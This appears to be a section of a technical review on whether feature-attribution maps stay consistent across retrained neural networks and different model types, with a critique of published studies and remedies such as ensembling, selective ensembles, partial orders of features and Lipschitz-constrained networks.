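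Crawford and colleagues exchanged masks between face networks, which directly tests the effect on the output. But the masks come from the maps under examination. If a method marks irrelevant pixels, covering them will barely change any model's output, and the models will seem alike. Covering the same randomly chosen regions of the input for both models and comparing the changes in output would avoid this.

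Masks can also miss redundant evidence. If a model outputs the higher of two readings and the readings are equal, setting either one to zero does not change the output. Covering one reading at a time would therefore suggest that the model uses neither. Covering both would reveal the dependence, but an image has far too many combinations of regions to test them all.

With artificial data, researchers can know in advance whether two models' maps should differ. Loncour and colleagues' models could tell their artificial sentences apart only by a first name, so if the maps had marked different words after each training run, the method would have been at fault. Researchers can also create models that are known to differ, for example by training one network on digits it can tell apart only by colour and another on digits it can tell apart only by shape. If the method gives both networks the same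 map for a red zero, it has failed to detect the difference.

Knowing how the data arose is not always enough, though. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a simulated epidemic, in which early infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. The values $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so do $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. A model trained on the early data could learn either pair, even if the researcher knows which one produced the data. Yet infections later peak at about 30% of the population with the first pair and under 5% with the second. Artificial data therefore show what a model uses only if no other evidence would work equally well, a condition that real tasks seldom meet.

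A researcher can be certain that two networks work the same way by making one from the other. Reordering the hidden neurons along with their connections leaves the output unchanged for every input, and so does doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it. If either change alters the attribution map, the attribution method is at fault.

LRP with the basic rule passes both tests, but the epsilon rule can fail the rescaling test. In the toy network from the LRP explanation, the input (1, 2) had the map (1.29, 2.57) with ε = 1. After we rescale the first hidden neuron in this way, the map is (1.47, 2.94), because the same ε is now smaller relative to the neuron's sum. Only the total changes here, but in a larger network ε would affect some neurons more than others, so the pattern could change too. The effect is tiny when ε is small.

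These tests apply only to models that compute the same function. Two separately trained networks will usually still differ after the best possible reordering, so the tests can show that a method is faulty but not why the maps from two real training runs differ.

### Models of different types

The same question arises when researchers change the type of model instead of retraining it. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared five classifiers on 24 tabular data sets. Four were built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest), and the fifth was logistic regression. The study used only inputs for which all five predicted the same class, on average 68.3% of the test data, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the SHAP maps of each pair of models.

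In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5, which the study counts as substantial disagreement. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. Another experiment also included neural networks:

| Models compared | Mean correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
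| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree model | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear model and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana B concludes that the type of model is the main cause of disagreement. This conclusion fits the linear and tree models better than the neural networks, whose maps differed from one another almost as much as they differed from the maps of other model types. Thackshanaramana B attributes the differences among neural networks to the randomness of training and acknowledges that the study's theory does not cover it. The study also cites *EvoXplain* (2025), in which Bensmail retrained models of a single type and sorted their explanations into distinct groups.

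The study's central evidence is a controlled experiment on 20 data sets. The maps of two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 for the maps of XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana B takes this as proof that training randomness does not explain the gap. But the study used default settings, and XGBoost does not sample its data at random by default, so the new seed probably produced the same model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models whose training is random.

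Part of the gap could also come from the attribution method. The study used one SHAP algorithm for tree models and another for logistic regression, and the two can treat absent features differently. The study found that each algorithm's results varied very little when repeated, but repetition cannot reveal a systematic difference between the algorithms.

The study also offers a mathematical argument that the maps of two tree models become identical as the data grow, because the models come to make the same predictions. The thermometers are a counterexample. If one tree uses only the first thermometer and another uses only the second, their predictions agree however much data there is, but the SHAP algorithm for trees gives all the relevance to the thermometer each tree uses.

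Most of the disagreement between the maps of tree and linear models is probably correct, because the models are different functions. All five models agreed on the selected inputs, but they did not all predict the same class on nearly a third of the test data.

In the Adult data set, for example, models predict people's income from census records. For 200 people who got the same prediction from both models, XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, family relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on years of education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might flag only the logistic regression. But the relationship column contains the values "husband" and "wife", so XGBoost can use information about sex without using the sex column. As with the thermometers, both maps can be accurate while each shows only one of two overlapping features.

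The study's example from COMPAS, a data set of US criminal defendants, is less convincing. For one defendant, XGBoost gave the most weight to prior convictions and logistic regression gave the most to age. The study reports a rank correlation of 0.30 between the two maps. From the printed weights, we calculate a value between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on how we rank the features the study does not list, so this pair would not count as substantial disagreement.

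One reply to such findings is that different models show complementary parts of the same evidence. Thackshanaramana B rejects this, arguing that complementary views would not concentrate the disagreement in certain inputs. When the maps of four models had an average correlation above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time. When the average was below 0.5, it agreed only 34.1% of the time.

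Complementary evidence could produce similar maps for one defendant and different maps for another. If a defendant has many prior convictions and is otherwise unremarkable, every accurate model has to rely on the convictions, so the maps would be similar. If another defendant also has many convictions but is young and faces a serious charge, several features support the same prediction. Each model can weight those features differently, so the maps would differ.

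## Ways to make maps more stable

The easiest way to get the same map after retraining is to reproduce the original training run exactly. Apicella and colleagues advise researchers to record the random states for the initial weights, the data order and dropout separately, along with the software and hardware, because a single general seed may not reproduce a run. This makes a result repeatable, but the map still depends on whichever seed the researcher chose.

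### Averaging over a pool

Averaging the maps of several networks reduces that dependence. Suppose that every map is the sum of a part that all runs share and noise that is independent between runs. If two single maps correlate at $r$, the shared part accounts for a fraction $r$ of each map's variance and the noise for $1-r$. Averaging $n$ maps leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by $n$. Two averages, each over $n$ different runs, therefore correlate at

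$$\frac{r}{r+\frac{1-r}{n}} = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.33$ and $n = 10$, the formula gives 0.83. The same formula applies to maps averaged over patients, with patients in place of runs.

Solving for $n$ shows the cost. To reach a correlation of $t$, a researcher needs

$$n = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}$$

networks per average. For the ResNet18 networks that Woerl and colleagues trained on Imagenette, a target of 0.9 would take 2 networks with Grad-CAM, 31 with the gradient and 81 with SHAP.

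The formula fails if the networks in a pool share noise. Suppose they all start from one pretrained network, and 30% of the variance in their maps comes from patterns common to all pretrained networks, 30% from this network's own pattern, and 40% from independent noise. Two maps from the pool correlate at 0.6, so the formula predicts 0.94 for averages of ten. But if the two averages come from different pretrained networks, they correlate at only 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3 + 0.04) = 0.47, and more runs can't raise this above 0.5. This would explain why Re Depaolini and Hasson's Grad-CAM maps agreed well between heads on one pretrained network but much less between pretrained networks, even after averaging.

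Averaging also helps less when the maps have different scales. If one of ten networks has scores 100 times as large as the others', the average is almost entirely that network's map. Scaling every map to the same vector length before averaging would prevent this.

### Ensembles for credit decisions

Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, tested averaging on five financial data sets. On each, they trained 1,000 small, fully connected networks that differed only in their initial weights. They did not use weight decay or dropout, either of which might have made the maps more alike. They then formed 50 ensembles that shared no networks and compared the maps for all 1,225 pairs of ensembles.

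Two measures compare the five highest-scored features in each map. Signed overlap is the share of these features that appear in both maps with the same sign. An exact match requires all five features and their signs to agree, in any order. The table shows results for SmoothGrad, with four trained networks in each ensemble.

| Data set | Features | Overlap, single networks | Overlap, ensembles | Exact match, single networks | Exact match, ensembles | Exact match, extended ensembles |
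|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 23 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| German Credit | 70 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Adult Income | 6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Default Credit | 90 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Averaging helped on every data set, but four networks were far too few for a reliable list of five reasons. On Default Credit, two ensembles of four gave the same list only 4% of the time. Overlap was high on Adult Income, but partly because any two sets of five features out of six share at least four. Larger ensembles did better; with gradient maps on Give Me Some Credit, the median chance of an exact match rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ensembles of 20.

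The extended ensembles in the last column make additional networks from the same four training runs in two ways. The first adds random noise to the weights or biases of one layer many times and averages the resulting copies. The second finds a curve between two trained networks along which the error stays low, and includes networks from points on that curve. On HELOC, gradient maps from ensembles of two trained networks extended in both ways matched exactly about 40% of the time. An ordinary ensemble needed 12 networks to reach the same rate.

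The saving applies only to training, because every prediction now requires running all the copies. Ley and colleagues found that stronger added noise could keep making the maps more alike even as accuracy fell. A rise in similarity can therefore come from smoothing the networks until they lose useful detail. To limit this, they chose a noise level that lowered accuracy by no more than 1%.

### Ensembles that can abstain

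*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proposes ensembles that can abstain from predicting. Each network votes for a class, and a statistical test checks whether the top class's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. If the p-value is above a threshold α, the ensemble abstains. With α = 0.05 and votes for only two classes, at least 9 of 10 networks, or 15 of 20, must agree. An ensemble of five always abstains at this threshold, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 2/32 = 0.0625.

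For any input, the ensemble has at most an α chance of returning a class other than the one most runs would choose. If each ensemble abstains on a share β of inputs, two ensembles disagree on at most a share 2(α + β) of inputs on average, counting cases where only one abstains. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, that is at most 16% of inputs.

The observed results were much better than that. Among 24 single networks that differed only in their seed, at least two disagreed on 57% of the test cases in German Credit and on 8.7% in Adult. Selective ensembles of ten or more networks never gave contradictory answers on any of the seven data sets. However, ensembles of 20 networks abstained on 1.4% to 3.6% of cases in six data sets and on 16.5% in German Credit, where accuracy fell from 74.7% for an ordinary ensemble to 66.4% if abstentions count as errors.

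This guarantee covers predictions but not maps. Black and colleagues prove that two classifiers can give the same label to every input and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. They build the second classifier from any smooth, bounded function unrelated to the task. Where the first classifier predicts "yes", they add a constant large enough to make the function positive, and where it predicts "no", they subtract one large enough to make the function negative. Adding or subtracting a constant does not change a gradient, so the second classifier keeps the unrelated function's gradients except near the boundaries between labels.

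The networks they trained also had unstable maps. For the same German Credit applicant, gradient maps from two seeds had an average rank correlation of 0.25 and shared 27% of their top five features. On a data set of seizure recordings, maps of the same recording from two networks had a rank correlation of 0.32, barely above the 0.29 for maps of different recordings from one network. On Fashion-MNIST, maps of the same image from two networks had an SSIM of 0.25, compared with 0.50 for maps of different images from one network.

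Averaging the maps roughly doubled their agreement on the main measures. Black and colleagues describe the increase as linear in the number of networks, whereas the formula predicts that most of it comes early, with agreement rising from 0.25 with one network to 0.63 with five and 0.87 with 20. A few networks with very large gradients could make the increase slower than predicted. Abstaining raised agreement further where it was frequent, especially on German Credit. It does so by removing the cases with the least stable maps from the average, without making any map more stable, and the applicants in those cases receive neither a decision nor an explanation.

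### Why ensembles can still look inconsistent

Watson and colleagues, by contrast, found that the consistency of their ensembles was 0.34 or lower. Their measure could explain the conflict, because it depends on how easily a classifier can identify which model produced a map, not on how similar the maps of one image are.

Suppose the classifier separates two networks along a single direction, and the means of their maps lie four standard deviations apart in that direction. Its accuracy is then 97.7% and the consistency is 0.05. Suppose we then replace each network with an average of ten. If the spread around each mean also consists of noise specific to each network, the distance and the spread both shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. Accuracy and consistency stay the same, although the correlation between maps of one image may have risen from 0.33 to 0.83. If the spread instead comes from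 differences between images that all networks respond to in the same way, only the distance shrinks, so accuracy falls to 74% and consistency rises to 0.53.

Other differences may also contribute. The ensemble for chest X-rays had only three networks, and averaging three maps would raise a correlation of 0.3 to just 0.56. Watson and colleagues worked with images, while most of the evidence for averaging comes from tables of numbers. None of the three studies reports both kinds of measure for the same ensembles, so the conflict is unresolved. The correlation between maps of the same image is more relevant to someone who will read only one map.

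### What an average map describes

If a hospital uses the whole ensemble, the average of the members' maps can be exactly the ensemble's map. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) explain in *Partial Order in Chaos* that this holds for SHAP and integrated gradients when the ensemble averages its members' outputs. It does not hold when the ensemble decides by majority vote, because a vote does not reflect how high each member's score was.

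The average map describes the pool of networks but may not describe any one of them, which matters if the hospital uses only one. Suppose five networks give three features the scores (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) and five others give them (0.1, 0.8, 0.3). The average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.30), which ranks the third feature last, although every network ranks it second. Another ten networks would probably produce a similar average, so the average map would be stable even though it gives the third feature the wrong rank for every network.

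Apicella and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a measure of spread with every average map, such as each feature's standard deviation or how often it ranks in the top k. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.35, 0.35 and 0, and the first two features each rank first in half of the networks. Readers can then see that 0.45 is an average of 0.8 and 0.1. They also suggest treating an input as uncertain when good models clearly disagree on it, instead of giving it a single unqualified explanation.

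### Keeping only what all good models agree on

Laberge and colleagues argue that even with a measure of spread, a user cannot tell which conclusions are safe. They trained five networks on an artificial task with four features. The correct answer depends equally on the first two features, less on the third and not at all on the fourth. For one input where the first two features have equal values, the networks' average SHAP scores were 3.90, 4.65, 2.23 and −0.15. The average therefore ranks the second feature above the first, although the two are equally important. Four of the five networks also ranked the second feature higher, and the one that ranked the first higher was the second most accurate.

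Their alternative keeps a statement only if it holds for every near-optimal model. Feature $i$ ranks above feature $j$ if its score has the larger absolute value in all of these models, and a feature appears only if its score has the same sign in all of them. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered. In the example, the first two features rank above the third, neither ranks above the other, and the fourth drops out. Unlike an average, each remaining statement is true of whichever near-optimal model someone deploys.

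For linear models with squared error, Laberge and colleagues can check the entire near-optimal set without training a pool. The set is an ellipsoid around the best weights, so a formula gives the highest and lowest value of any weighted sum of the weights. Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $c$, and let the best weights be $\hat w_1$ and $\hat w_2$. If a model's mean squared error may exceed the lowest by ε, the difference between its weights lies in the range

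$$(\hat w_1-\hat w_2) \pm \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-c}} .$$

Suppose the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and both features equal 1, so that the scores equal the weights. If the features are uncorrelated, the first ranks above the second in every model until ε reaches 0.02. If their correlation is 0.9, this holds only until ε reaches 0.002. For two thermometers that always give the same reading, the range of scores is infinite, so the method does not rank one above the other.

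Keeping only the statements that hold across all near-optimal models leaves fewer statements. In a test on house prices, Laberge and colleagues used additive models, which sum one separate function per feature, and allowed up to $200 more error than the best model had. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, the near-optimal models predicted between $40,000 and $83,000. In all of them, poor overall quality and a small first floor mattered most. In the best model, the lack of a garage also lowered the predicted price, but the method left this out because other near-optimal models gave it the opposite sign. The researchers had removed one feature from every strongly correlated pair before the test. With all features included, the models would probably have agreed on less.

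The method covers additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not neural networks. A researcher could apply the same rule to a pool of trained networks, but the result would depend on the size of the pool. If each network independently puts one feature above another with a probability of 95%, ten networks all do so 60% of the time and 100 networks only 0.6% of the time. Requiring agreement from a smaller share of the networks, such as 90%, would keep more statements, but they might not hold for the deployed network.

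### Ranking regions instead of pixels

Another way to report less detail is to score whole regions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which does this for an entire data set. It divides every image into the same regions, averages the attribution in each, and ranks the regions within each image. The network's profile is the median rank of each region over all test images. Averaging within regions cancels some of the pixel noise, and ranking removes differences in scale.

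OSCAR compares the profiles of three networks. In one experiment, the network being tested learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs, all but 50 of which showed blond women or men with other hair colours. A second network learned to predict gender, and a third learned hair colour from more balanced photographs. A partial correlation measures how far the first two profiles agree beyond what the third explains. This correlation was 0.96 for ResNet50 and 0.85 for InceptionV3, which suggests that the hair classifiers relied on gender.

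These correlations changed little between seeds but did change when the networks learned something different. As the researchers added more blond men and women with other hair colours to the training data, the partial correlation fell and eventually became negative. A method that ignored the model could not have produced this change, so insensitivity to the model does not fully explain the stability between seeds.

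Achara and colleagues show that correlations between profiles are stable across seeds, but only for Grad-CAM maps of faces. They don't show this for the rankings of regions, and two networks could both change their rankings after retraining while their profiles still correlate as strongly with each other. Averaging within regions probably contributed little to the stability, because there was hardly any pixel noise to remove. The regions were smaller than the cells of ResNet50's original Grad-CAM map, which each cover about 32 × 32 pixels. The median over 1,000 test images is a more likely source of the stability, but using it means that the profile can't explain an individual prediction and that the images must be at least roughly aligned.

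### Constraining the network

The remedies so far leave the training of each network as it is. Fel and colleagues instead trained 1-Lipschitz networks, which satisfy

$$|f(x_1)-f(x_2)| \le |x_1-x_2|$$

for every pair of inputs. A small change to the image can therefore change the output only slightly, and the gradient can never be longer than 1. They compared these networks with ordinary ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using five training folds, and reported the following ReCo scores.

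| Method | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The methods based on input gradients improved most, which is consistent with the constraint preventing the erratic changes in slope that make gradients noisy. Grad-CAM barely changed, and Grad-CAM++ became worse. MeGe, which more closely measures retraining stability, also rose for every method except Grad-CAM++.

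The limit on the gradient cannot be the whole explanation. Dividing any ordinary network's output by a large enough constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing the predicted labels or the ranking of the pixels in a gradient map. Any real improvement must come from what the network learns when trained under the constraint. It may learn a simpler function that varies less between runs, but the experiment does not test this.

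The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because ReCo, as Fel and colleagues define it, depends partly on how often only one of two models is correct. Accuracies ranged over 78 ± 4%, so the two kinds of network may have disagreed at different rates. An accuracy of 78% is also low for CIFAR-10, where ordinary ResNets often exceed 90%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much less accurate a constrained network would be than a well-trained ordinary one.

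### Choosing models by their maps

Researchers can also train many networks and keep the one with the most consistent maps, as Majdandzic and colleagues proposed for genomics. This requires no change to training and no extra computation once the network is in use. But in their tests, the network with the most consistent maps was not the best predictor.

Choosing a model this way also does not make its map stable under retraining. Networks selected from different pools might each mark patterns consistently but mark different patterns from one another. To find out whether they do, a researcher would have to repeat the whole procedure, including the selection, and compare the maps of the selected networks.
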